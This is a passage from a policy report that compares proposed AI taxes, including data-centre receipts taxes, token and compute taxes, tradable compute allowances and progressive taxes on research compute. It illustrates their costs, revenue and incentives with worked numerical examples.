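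The other argument is that a few companies are collecting most of AI's gains while many workers may lose from it. Wyden wants to prioritise people whom AI harms economically. KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026) reports that Gallego's 10% tax would pay for community investment. His plan also includes a public jobs programme and a separate tax on companies that automate work. He objects that employers owe payroll tax on people but not on machines. A data-centre tax would make the machines a little more expensive without removing the payroll tax, which is probably why he proposes both new taxes.

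If US AI data centres need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, as Epoch AI projects, and earn revenue at the yardstick site's rate, a 3% tax would raise roughly $4 to $6 billion a year before exemptions. Shared equally, that is around $30 to $45 per US household. The money could pay for retraining or bill relief in the worst-affected areas, but not for much of a response to widespread job losses.

Lautz and colleagues, who work at the Tax Foundation, reply that existing corporate, capital gains and property taxes will capture any exceptional profits from AI. This is a serious objection if the profits arrive and the companies pay tax on them in the United States. Supporters want money earlier, while companies are still building and deducting the cost. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers began arguing over which tax to adopt before agreeing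 on its purpose. Their complaint has some support, since Wyden's white paper includes a request for comments on how to spend the revenue.

### Taking away tax breaks

Warner's bill would end bonus depreciation, also called full expensing, for AI data centres. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, instead of over several years as under ordinary depreciation. The total deduction is the same, so the company benefits by paying tax later.

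The yardstick site has about $3 billion of computing hardware. At a 21% tax rate, deducting the full amount immediately saves $630 million in tax. If the company had to deduct it in five equal yearly amounts instead, the tax savings would have a present value of about $543 million at an 8% discount rate. The delay costs the company $87 million, or 2% of the site's construction cost. Actual US schedules put more of the deduction into the early years, so the true cost would be a little lower.

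A company without taxable profits loses much less, because it could not have used the whole deduction in the first year. Warner's bill therefore costs profitable companies the most, the opposite of a receipts tax.

Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with about $26 billion of it coming in the first four years. By 2034 the bill would slightly reduce annual revenue, because companies would be claiming the deductions it had postponed. Allowing for slower economic growth reduces the ten-year total to $18.2 billion.

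The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from $17.5 billion in the low case to about $46.5 billion in the high case, depending mostly on how many sites the bill covers. A data centre counts as an AI data centre if at least 20% of its use is for AI, but Lautz and colleagues note that the bill doesn't explain how to measure this. The central case assumes that the bill affects $65 billion of investment in 2027, while the high case starts at $101 billion. Even the high case could be too low, because Wyden's white paper puts hyperscalers' data-centre spending in 2026 at roughly $700 billion.

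Owners could also keep the write-off by earning a Gold or Platinum rating from LEED, which certifies energy-efficient and environmentally sound buildings. Qualifying would be worth up to $87 million to the owner of the yardstick site. It would make the building greener without reducing the number of chips.

Wyden's draft would also deny the write-off, and it would remove the research credit and some of the tax advantages of real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property and avoid corporate tax by paying out most of their income. According to the Cato Institute, the change would stop privately held trusts from buying data centres of 25 MW or more but let publicly traded ones own them. This change would affect who owns data centres more than how much computing they do.

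Moreno's bill would impose a federal tax on data centres equal to the state and local tax breaks they receive. If Ohio exempted a data centre from $10 million in sales tax, the federal government would collect $10 million from the company. The company would be no better off, and Ohio would have given up the revenue for nothing. States would have good reason to stop offering incentives, and if they all did, the tax would raise nothing.

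Ohio has committed at least $2.3 billion in sales-tax exemptions to data centres, according to WOWO's *Ohio Sen. Bernie Moreno Calls for End to Data Center Tax Subsidies*. The Texas comptroller expects that state's exemptions to cost about $3.3 billion over the next two years, and FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation to repeal data center sales* reports that a majority of state senators have signed a bill to repeal them. CPA Practice Advisor's *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (2026) describes a $4.5 million break over ten years on a $136 million expansion that would create ten jobs. A proportional break on the yardstick site would be worth about $146 million.

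Moreno's tax depends on what counts as an incentive. Oregon has no sales tax, so data centres there avoid it without needing an exemption. The bill's effect on federal tax breaks is also unclear. Mayer Brown says it would bar data centres from bonus depreciation and Opportunity Zones, while Akin says the bill supports such a change through a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force.

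### Alberta's levy on computer hardware

Alberta plans to charge a 2% levy on computer hardware in grid-connected data centres that draw at least 75 MW. According to a law-firm summary published on Mondaq in September 2025, when the province was still settling the details, Alberta does not tax this equipment through sales or property taxes as other places do. The levy would bring in some revenue before new data centres make a profit.

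Companies can credit the full levy against Alberta's corporate income tax. A company that owes $10 million in levy and $12 million in income tax pays $12 million in total, while one that owes the same levy but no income tax pays $10 million. The province says the levy will have no net effect on a data centre once it is profitable and paying tax.

How quickly a company uses up the credit depends on its profit margin. The levy on the yardstick site's hardware would be $60 million, and Alberta's corporate tax rate is 8%. With revenue of $850 million and a 10% margin, the site would owe $6.8 million a year in provincial tax and would need almost nine years to use up the credit, if Alberta lets it carry the unused part forward. At 8% interest, the wait would cost it about $18 million. With a 30% margin, it would use up the credit in three years. A company that never makes a profit would lose the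 whole $60 million, although Alberta has said it may let companies defer payment in the early stages.

This assumes the levy is charged once, on purchase. If Alberta collected 2% of the hardware's original cost every year, the site would need a taxable profit of $750 million a year to offset it. Hardly any data centre could earn that much, so the levy would become a permanent cost.

The exemption for sites off the grid may not matter much, because most large data centres want a grid connection as backup even when they generate their own power, according to Mondaq. Alberta's grid operator restrains building far more directly than the 2% levy, which is unlikely to matter to a developer who can't get a connection. In June 2025 the operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 MW through 2028, when developers had applied for more than 16,000 MW.

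### The US charge on chips sold to China

The US government also charged companies to export chips it had previously blocked. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules, and sales stopped. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for export licences. Congress had not passed any such tax. Lawyers questioned whether the arrangement was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

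In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A proclamation in January 2026 made this charge an import tariff. The chips, made in Taiwan, would enter the United States for testing, incur the 25% tariff there and then go on to China, so the government could say it was taxing an import.

Sales stayed small mainly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips and wanted them to use Chinese ones. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% charge would come to about $7.5 million. Chinese customs officials then held up H200 shipments in early 2026. The charge loosened the rules, since companies could pay to do what a ban had prevented.

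### Costs at the yardstick site

Virginia has charged data-centre operators a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity since 1 July 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The tax runs for two years, and the state can keep up to $600 million a year. Techstrong IT reports that operators can get refunds of anything collected above that, so once the industry reaches the cap, using more electricity lowers its average tax per kilowatt-hour.

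| Measure | Cost to the yardstick site | Share of its $850 million yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden, if the rate were 3% | $25.5 million a year | 3% |
| Gallego, 10% | $85 million a year | 10% |
| Moreno, if the site had an Ohio-style tax break | about $15 million a year for ten years | 1.7% |
| Warner, without a LEED rating | $87 million, or about $22 million a year for five years | 2.6% |
| Alberta, if the levy falls once | $60 million, less later tax credits | 7%, once |
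| Virginia, in force | $7.8 million a year | 0.9% |

Only Gallego's tax would noticeably reduce how much computing customers buy. If operators passed the full tax on to customers and demand had the first section's illustrative elasticity of −0.5, use would fall by about 5%. Under the same assumptions, Wyden's tax at 3% would reduce use by about 1.5%.

### Where companies would build

A federal receipts tax applies in every state, so it gives companies little reason to prefer one state over another. In the Tax Foundation's model, state and local taxes on the same data centre are about $18 million a year higher in Santa Clara County than in Charlotte, nearly three times what Michel's 3% tax would add. Companies have still built many data centres in Santa Clara, close to their customers and engineers. Moreno's bill would affect the choice of state more than the other three, because it would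 cancel the offers states use to outbid one another.

Moving abroad is the bigger risk. Gallego's tax would cost the yardstick site more than its electricity bill of $59 million, so if other costs were equal, the owner could pay more than twice as much for power in another country and still spend less overall. Other costs often differ, because companies also need export licences for the chips, grid connections and customers nearby. Lautz and colleagues warn that Warner's bill could drive investment overseas as well. That seems less likely, because US tax law already denies bonus depreciation for equipment used mainly abroad, so the bill would reduce an advantage that US sites have over foreign ones.

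On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US technology companies that build AI data centres in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. Such a tax would close the gap in Wyden's white paper, but Trump gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his officials about it.

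## Taxes on tokens and computation, and tradable compute allowances

Governments would charge a proposed token tax where the customer uses the AI's answer, so a company could not escape it by moving its data centre abroad. A proposed tax on computation would apply where the chips are. The economists who have worked out these taxes in most detail want them to replace the income tax that governments would lose if AI took over paid work. A third proposal, for compute allowances that companies could trade, is meant to save energy and help small AI companies. None of these proposals was designed to slow frontier AI, although some economists would use a compute tax to slow automation.

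### What each tax would reach

Suppose a customer in Greece uses a model that runs on servers in Norway. Greece could put a token tax on the sale, and Norway could tax the operations. Most countries are like Greece, with many users and few advanced chips. This is one reason Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for token taxes in *Position*.

The two taxes also treat large and small models differently. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a model with half a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations in a 750-token exchange, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations per million tokens. A token tax of $0.50 per million tokens would therefore cost this model's users about the same as a computation tax of $0.50 per 10¹⁸ operations. For a model a tenth of the size, the token tax would be unchanged, but the computation tax would fall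 to about $0.05 per million tokens.

A computation tax also applies to training unless the law exempts it. At the same rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost its developer $500 million in tax. A token tax would raise nothing from that run until customers began to use the model.

Irwin and colleagues object that a computation tax shrinks as software improves. If a developer halves the operations needed to write a website's code, it halves its computation tax, although the code replaces just as much human work. That is a good argument for taxing tokens instead if the government wants to make up for lost taxes on wages. A computation tax is better for reducing electricity use, because it falls when operations fall.

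### A token tax on final users

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money if machines did most paid work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula of theirs for the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to pay. With ε = 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when α is 40%, and under 10% when α is 90%.

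Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from work to consumption for as long as humans remain the main consumers. A token tax fits this plan if it falls only on final users. The seller would add it to a consumer's bill, as with value-added tax (VAT), and business customers would be exempt. At a 10% rate, a consumer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay $2 a month in tax, while a law firm that spends $20,000 a month would pay no tax.

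The exemption rests on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government should generally avoid taxing what businesses use in production. Such taxes distort how firms produce, and they can compound. If a government taxed the same computation at 10% in each of three successive sales, the final price would rise by 33%.

Korinek and Lockwood count a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital, which discourages investment. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version, they compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They would rely on such taxes only if autonomous AI systems absorbed much of the economy's output, leaving little human consumption to tax. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on those systems' capital then equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%.

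The paper analyzes taxes only as a way to raise revenue. A footnote excludes taxes meant to steer innovation or reduce existential risk, so the paper's case against compute taxes doesn't settle whether a government should use one to slow frontier AI. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which, according to the paper, had no input into the analysis.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that, with the business exemption, a token tax is little more than an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services. He is largely right, and that makes the tax easy to run. But the exemption also leaves out much of the activity that makes people worry about jobs. For example, a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would pay no token tax on the software.

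### Who counts the tokens

Irwin and colleagues also propose a percentage tax on final users, with an exemption for AI companies below a revenue threshold. If the rate is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company would owe $0.10. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the number of tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

They expect some companies to cheat. A provider could report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it billed to customers, or run a cheaper model than the one it declared. It could also conceal reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer and which the customer often can't see. Their audit has three stages, each used when the one before it fails:

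| Stage | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Black-box audit | Compares reported tokens with the cloud provider's own logs, without looking inside the model |
| Norm-based tax | Charges for the average use of that type of model, ignoring the company's own count |
| White-box audit | Inspects how the model generates its output, using information the company must disclose |

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages depend on methods that are not yet reliable. For now, a tax authority would need the third stage, which companies will resist because it exposes trade secrets. The cloud provider is also a weak check when it is the company developing the AI. Irwin and colleagues would give a combined company the same duties, but that company would then be auditing its own tax bill.

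A tax on the price avoids much of this difficulty because the authority can work from invoices. A fixed tax per token requires token counts. It would also treat languages unequally, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Irwin and colleagues would set separate norm rates for different languages.

A computation tax may be easier to audit because cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the work looks like training or inference. Those records give an independent estimate of operations on rented chips, but there is no such outside record when a developer owns the chips.

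### Matching the tax to the harm

Faivre and Cen start with the harm a government wants to address, then look for something the government can measure. The table lists their main pairings of harms and measurable quantities.

| Harm | What the government would tax | Who would owe the tax | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost payroll tax | Companies' purchases of AI, by token or by price | The company using AI | Misses AI that companies run in-house |
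| Lost payroll tax | AI profits above a threshold | The company making the profit | Companies must separate AI profits from others |
| Strain on power and water | Purchases of data-centre computing | The customer | Misses companies with their own data centres |
| Strain on power and water | Electricity and water use | The data-centre operator | Meters cannot identify AI |
| Risks from very large models | Profits above an ordinary level | The largest developers | Treats beneficial and harmful uses alike |
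| Privacy loss and discrimination | Perhaps nothing | Nobody | A price could imply that some violations are acceptable |

The first row conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for business use. Faivre and Cen would consider taxing business use because it is what displaces workers, whereas Korinek and Lockwood would exempt it because it makes the economy more productive. A government that wants to raise revenue with the least harm to growth has reason to keep the exemption, but one that wants to slow the replacement of workers has to drop it.

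Faivre and Cen recommend taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers can switch to something less harmful. They recommend taxing further upstream when an activity does irreversible harm merely by taking place, such as releasing a powerful model without safeguards, which no later tax on users can undo. By this reasoning, a tax aimed at frontier risk should fall on the developer. But the profit tax they suggest for large models would charge two equally profitable developers the same, even if one took far greater risks.

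In the United States, a tax has a procedural advantage over most regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation. A scheme that gave allowances away would raise little or no revenue, so it would probably need the usual 60 Senate votes.

### What happens when prices fall

A fixed tax of $0.50 per million tokens is 25% of a $2 price. If the price falls 80%, to $0.40, the same tax is 125% of the price. A tax set at 25% of the price would stay in proportion, but the government would collect only $0.10 per million tokens instead of $0.50. OpenAI cut Luna's list price by 80% in one day in July 2026.

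The next table assumes that customers would buy 100 million tokens at $2 without a tax, that sellers pass on the full tax, and that the elasticity of demand is −0.5, the illustrative value from the first section.

| Tax | Price before tax | Tokens bought | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | 100 million | $0 |
| None | $0.40 | 224 million | $0 |
| Fixed $0.50 | $2.00 | 89 million | $45 |
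| Fixed $0.50 | $0.40 | 149 million | $75 |
| 25% of price | $2.00 | 89 million | $45 |
| 25% of price | $0.40 | 200 million | $20 |

The fixed tax restrains use much more after the price cut, but use still grows by two-thirds. Revenue from the percentage tax falls by more than half because sales grow too slowly to make up for the lower price. That revenue would rise if demand were elastic enough for total spending to grow as prices fell.

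Fixed token taxes also favour expensive models. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and a small one $0.20. A tax of $0.50 per million tokens would cut the large model's price from 50 times the small model's to 15 times. Some customers would switch to the large model, which is a poor result for a government worried about the most capable systems. A percentage tax leaves the price ratio unchanged. A computation tax would raise the ratio only if the large model performed more than 50 times as many operations per token as the small one.

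### How tradable allowances would work

Bornstein and Bedi borrow their scheme from emissions trading, in which companies receive permits to pollute and can sell those they do not need. Their AI allowances would cover the power that companies above some threshold of operations use for inference. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think capping it would be unrealistic and would harm research. Their main concerns are emissions and the cost of competing against large AI companies.

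A regulator would give companies the allowances for free, so that they would have less reason to move abroad. A company could save unused allowances for later years, sell them or buy more. It would face a heavy penalty for using more compute than its allowances covered.

The simplest way to divide up allowances is to give each company a fraction of its past use:

Aᵢ = γHᵢ.

Aᵢ is company i's allotment, Hᵢ is its past use, and γ is a number below one. Bornstein and Bedi prefer a benchmark, which rewards companies that are already efficient:

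Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ.

In their version, Oᵢ is the number of operations the company performs and B is the benchmark for power per operation. Cᵢ is an adjustment, normally one, that the regulator can raise for a company using clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. If the company's own power use per operation is Eᵢ, its allowances cover this many operations:

Fᵢ = Aᵢ / Eᵢ.

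The figures below are for two hypothetical companies with a benchmark of 1 and no adjustment.

| | Efficient company | Inefficient company |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100 | 100 |
| Allowances received | 100 | 100 |
| Power per operation | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Operations its allowances cover | 125 | 80 |
| Allowances needed for 100 operations | 80 | 125 |
| Position before trading | 20 spare | 25 short |

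The inefficient company wants to buy 25 allowances, but the efficient one has only 20 to sell, so together they must save five. If the cheapest way to do so is to replace old chips at $30 per allowance saved, the price of an allowance will settle near $30, because above that price the inefficient company would rather replace chips than buy. With trading, the savings are made wherever they cost least, and the efficient company earns about $600 from selling its 20 allowances.

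The benchmark formula is seriously flawed because it would eventually reward the efficient company for computing more. It ties allowances to operations without capping the total, so a company that doubles its computing eventually receives twice as many allowances. Once allotments catch up with use, the efficient company uses up 0.8 of an allowance for each extra operation and receives a full one.

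Tightening the benchmark each year would not necessarily reduce total operations, though Bornstein and Bedi expect it to. If the benchmark and a company's power per operation both halve, its allowances cover as many operations as before. To cap power use, the regulator would have to fix the total number of allowances and scale every company's share to fit. To cap computation, it would have to issue allowances for operations.

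Their measure of efficiency also gives no lasting reward for better software. A company that needs half as many operations for each answer uses half the power, but its next allotment is also halved. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a model of efficiency, and much of that efficiency came from this kind of software design. A regulator could reward such improvements by measuring output in answers or tokens, but would then face the counting problems of a token tax.

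### What the trading model shows

Bornstein and Bedi also model how much computing a company would choose. Let x be the number of operations and a the cost of each. The company's error rate falls as 1/xᵏ, where a higher k means that extra computing reduces errors faster. Without a trading scheme, the company maximises

u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax,

which gives

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme, a company can also sell y operations' worth of allowances at price b, or buy if y is negative. Its own operations and those it sells cannot exceed its allotment F. The best choices become

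x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) and y* = F − x*.

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme. At an allowance price of 0.01, it performs 7.07, a cut of 29%. If it received allowances for 10, it sells the spare 2.93 and ends up better off than without the scheme. If it received allowances for fewer than about 8.3, it ends up worse off.

The cut follows directly from the assumption that allowances have a positive price. An ordinary tax of b per operation would produce the same cut, and the size of the company's allotment has no effect on how much it computes. Bornstein and Bedi assume the price instead of deriving it from the number of allowances, but their formulas can supply one. If all companies are identical and receive allowances for F operations each, the market balances when each performs exactly F. The price is then

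b = k/F^(k+1) − a.

With the same values, allotments of 10 give a price of zero because they require no cut. Allotments of 8 give a price of about 0.006, and allotments of 5 give 0.03. The scheme therefore works only if the regulator makes allowances scarce.

In the model, companies with generous allotments can also gain from the scheme by selling allowances. Their gains come at the expense of the companies that buy them, and companies as a whole do worse than they would without the scheme. Society could still benefit from lower emissions, which the model leaves out.

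### Why a unit of computing is not like a tonne of carbon

Trading compute allowances could greatly increase risk even if total computing stays the same, because the risk depends on how the computing is used. For example, a hospital might sell its allowances to a company that uses them to search for weaknesses in other people's software. Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whichever factory emits it.

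Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with taxes on proxies, since using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. The differences in harm are probably far larger with AI, and officials can't identify them by location. A weak model may be harmless however much computing it uses, while a single answer from a much more capable one could help somebody plan an attack.

This objection is weaker for Bornstein and Bedi's own aims, because power use is fairly directly linked to emissions and the adjustment factor can allow for cleaner electricity. It becomes serious if a government uses the scheme for safety. The regulator could require more allowances for risky work, perhaps five per operation for the most capable models. But it would need to rank models by risk, and if it could do that reliably, it might prefer to restrict the dangerous ones directly.

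A company could also save its allowances for several years and then run a very large amount of computing at once, and that burst could itself be dangerous. A similar burst of carbon emissions would matter little, because the damage depends mostly on the total in the atmosphere.

### The case for slowing automation

The Cato Institute quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, as calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". He and Daron Acemoglu have argued that new technology brings broad prosperity only when it makes workers more productive and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Irwin and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew rapidly but real wages stagnated. A slower transition would give workers time to retrain and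 governments time to repair their finances.

Albrecht replies that taxing an input makes everything produced with it more expensive. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objects that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). A tax on all computing would slow that work along with the automation of office jobs.

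The damage would depend on how much of its budget a project spends on computing. If a drug company spends 5% of its research budget on computing, a 10% tax would add 0.5% to its research costs. The same tax would add 5% to the costs of a small weather-forecasting firm that spends half its budget on computing. A government could exempt medicine and science, but Albrecht warns that every exemption would attract lobbying and disputes over definitions.

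He also relies on Diamond and Mirrlees's rule against taxing inputs. Korinek and Lockwood describe an exception to this rule, from work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. When it is costly to compensate workers after the fact, a government may do better to discourage technology that replaces them and favour technology that makes them more productive. A token or compute tax could help do this. The approach stops working once machines can do nearly everything, because little human work is left to support.

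Albrecht goes further and suggests that the best tax could be negative, in effect a subsidy. Companies that buy chips help chipmakers learn to make them more cheaply, and new uses of AI can lead to inventions that others profit from. He does not press for a subsidy because he distrusts arguments based on unmeasured side effects. The same doubt applies to setting a precise tax rate for the risks of AI.

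Others would change the existing tax system. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, suggests fixing the imbalance that Senator Gallego also criticises, in which companies owe payroll tax on workers but not on machines. This would reduce the incentive to automate without requiring a definition of computing, but it would not restrain a developer training a dangerous model.

### Revenue against deterrence

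Texas congressman Greg Casar wants an AI tax both to slow job losses and to fund a jobs programme. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, object that the two aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax.

How soon the conflict appears depends on how strongly customers respond to price. The table compares the first section's elasticity of −0.5 with a much stronger response of −3, which is plausible when customers can easily switch to an untaxed provider. It assumes that sellers pass on the whole tax, and shows revenue as a share of customers' spending before the tax.

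| Tax rate | Use left at −0.5 | Revenue at −0.5 | Use left at −3 | Revenue at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 75% | 8% |
| 50% | 82% | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| 100% | 71% | 71% | 13% | 13% |

When customers respond weakly, raising the tax reduces use and brings in more money at every rate in the table. The conflict Gordon and Patel describe appears in the last column, where revenue peaks at a 50% rate and then falls. In general, if the elasticity ε is below −1, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (|ε| − 1). A broad tax that is hard to avoid could therefore serve both of Casar's aims for some time, but a narrow one could not.

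High tax rates also reduce economic output. A common approximation puts the loss at ½|ε|t² of spending on the taxed service, where ε is the price elasticity of demand and t is the tax rate. With an elasticity of −0.5, the loss is 0.25% of spending at a 10% rate and 6.25% at a 50% rate, so a tax five times as high causes 25 times the loss. The formula covers only the value lost to buyers and sellers, so society could still benefit overall if the forgone computing would have caused serious harm.

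Gordon and Patel think even a well-designed AI tax would make little difference to US public debt. They cite a forecast that federal debt will grow from 101% of national output to 175% by 2056. In the most favourable AI scenario they discuss, it still reaches about 126%. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively. Korinek also expects little from a tax on computing. Albrecht quotes him as saying it "would raise a little bit of money".

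### Relocation and private hardware

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that a US compute tax would push investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. ITIF also expects the tax to hold back productivity by making AI more expensive for small firms. The relocation argument is strong against one country's tax on chips or operations but much weaker against a token tax, because a US customer would owe the same tax on an answer computed in Brazil.

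ITIF also doubts that governments need the money. It calculates that tax revenue would decline only if labour's share of US income fell by five percentage points in a single year, and that share has fallen very slowly in the past. This is reassuring about ordinary automation, but Korinek and Lockwood consider a far larger change. They are also concerned with revenue as a share of output, which can fall even while total revenue rises.

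Token taxes can also cause disputes between countries. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because many of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries should adopt a token tax as a group, since a bloc as large as the European Union is harder to intimidate.

Companies can avoid a token tax more easily with open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so a company can download a model and run it on its own servers. It then buys no tokens, so there is no invoice to tax. Suppose an outside provider charges $2 per million tokens and running an open model in-house costs $2.20. A 25% token tax raises the provider's price to $2.50, which makes running the model in-house cheaper.

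A company can avoid the tax by running an open-weight model itself, which requires only hardware and staff. Faivre and Cen underestimate this problem when they argue that few ordinary companies would build their own AI to avoid a modest tax because developing a model from scratch is expensive. They also suggest adding a tax on data centres, which would reach larger private installations. Avoidance matters less under Korinek and Lockwood's version, because businesses would be exempt and few consumers own the hardware to run a large model.

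Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, along with secure hardware that could confirm how a company had used them. That might work for large clusters, but it would be far harder to cover older chips, gaming computers and laptops, which can run smaller models.

A token tax that drives risky users to private hardware could do more harm than it prevents. A company that sells access to its model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them, but nobody can do that once a user runs the model privately. The tax would then reduce the number of taxable tokens while making the remaining risk harder to control.

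## A progressive tax on the compute AI developers use for research

A token tax applies only when people use a model. Several writers who want to slow the development of the most capable AI propose charging developers earlier, for the data, training runs and experiments that go into a model. These proposals are untested, and most do not specify rates.

### Taxing data and training runs

An early idea, from the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, was a data tax. It would depend on the size of a model and the amount of data its developer trains it on. In its simplest form, the fee for a model with P parameters and D bytes of training data is

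Φ(P, D) = max(γPD − K, 0).

γ is the rate, which can differ between text, images and other data, and K is an allowance that spares small models. A developer that trains an existing model further owes the fee for all the data the model has now seen, minus the fee for what it had seen before:

tax = Φ(P, D_final) − Φ(P, D_initial).

Suppose a government wants to charge $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text. Ignoring K, the rate is then about $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ per parameter per byte. At that rate, the developer of a model that detects skin cancer from images, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, owes 73 cents. The subtraction stops developers from saving tax by training in stages. With an allowance of $100 million, the large model's developer owes $900 million for a single run. If the developer stops halfway and resumes later, it pays $400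 million and then $500 million.

By a common estimate, a training run takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this tax is close to a flat charge on training compute. A government could make it steeper, for example by squaring the number of parameters, but a steep fee works only if officials know roughly where the danger begins. If a $1 trillion fee blocks a dangerous model and a developer then finds a way to build it with half as many parameters, a flat-rate fee falls to $500 billion and still blocks it, while a very steep one could fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million.

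Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, still prefers a steep tax on training runs, one that rises faster than the model size, compute and data used. He gives no formula, but if the tax were proportional to the number of operations raised to the power 1.5, the tax on a run with ten times as many operations would be about 32 times as high.

Mowshowitz was responding to a proposal to tax each request that software sends to a model. He objects that this would discourage ordinary, low-risk use but not training. It might even push developers to train more powerful models, since a fixed charge per request favours them, as a fixed token tax does. A tax on training pushes developers towards smaller models. He also thinks a training tax would be easier to enforce, because large runs are easier to find than requests, and an inspector who finds a model in use can ask whether its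 developer paid.

Both taxes charge developers the same amount for the same run, regardless of who goes first. If most of the danger comes from reaching a capability for the first time, they charge the first developer too little relative to those that follow. Suppose one developer trains a model with a new capability and three rivals match it within a year. The rivals' models probably add less danger than the first did, but a tax of $100 million on each run would charge the first developer only a quarter of the total.

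A government could instead set the tax threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If that run used 10²⁷ operations and the tax applied above 30% of that, a developer that trained with 2 × 10²⁷ operations would pay tax on 1.7 × 10²⁷ of them, and one that trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would pay on 10²⁶. The first developer would use five times as much compute and owe 17 times as much tax. This design taxes followers lightly, but they also pose risks. The fourth developer to reach a capability may have worse security than the first, and pressure from followers is one reason the leaders hurry. Because only a handful of companies can advance the frontier, a government might also find it simpler to require permission for the largest runs than to tax them.

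### Four limits on research compute

Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would tax all the compute a developer uses for research, not just its largest runs. The tax is meant for a government that has seen substantial evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment, or AI improving itself faster than society can adapt. He thinks the United States could use it under an international agreement, or alone if its lead over China grew large enough. He isn't calling for a slowdown now and is unsure whether one will ever be desirable.

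Under his plan, a developer pays nothing until its yearly research compute passes a threshold, which spares small firms. Above the threshold, the tax on each further unit rises. A hard cap limits the year's total, and a separate cap applies to any single training run. A developer can exceed the ordinary yearly cap if a regulator approves its safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. The government can change the caps and rates as evidence comes in.

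In line with Weitzman's comparison of charges and caps, Calero uses the tax for harms that grow smoothly, such as institutions having too little time to adapt, and the yearly cap for harms that could appear suddenly, such as a system its developer can't control.

He gives no rates, so the schedule below is invented for illustration. It measures research compute in units of 10²⁷ operations and assumes that each unit costs $1 billion before tax.

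| Research compute in a year | Tax on each unit | Price of a further unit |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 units | None | $1.0 billion |
| 2 to 10 units | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10 to 30 units | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Above 30 units | Over the cap | Unavailable |

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 5 units | 20 units |
| Cost before tax | $5 billion | $20 billion |
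| Total tax | $0.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Tax as a share of that cost | 12% | 58% |
| Price of a further unit | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

The larger developer uses four times as much compute and pays about 19 times as much tax. The figures in the last row affect behaviour most, because a developer deciding whether to run another experiment compares the experiment's value with the price of the next unit of compute. The first section's illustrative elasticity of −0.5 is a guess about customers rather than researchers, but if it applied here, the smaller developer would cut its research compute by 9% and the larger one by 29%, to about 14 units. The larger developer's tax bill would then drop to $5.7 billion.

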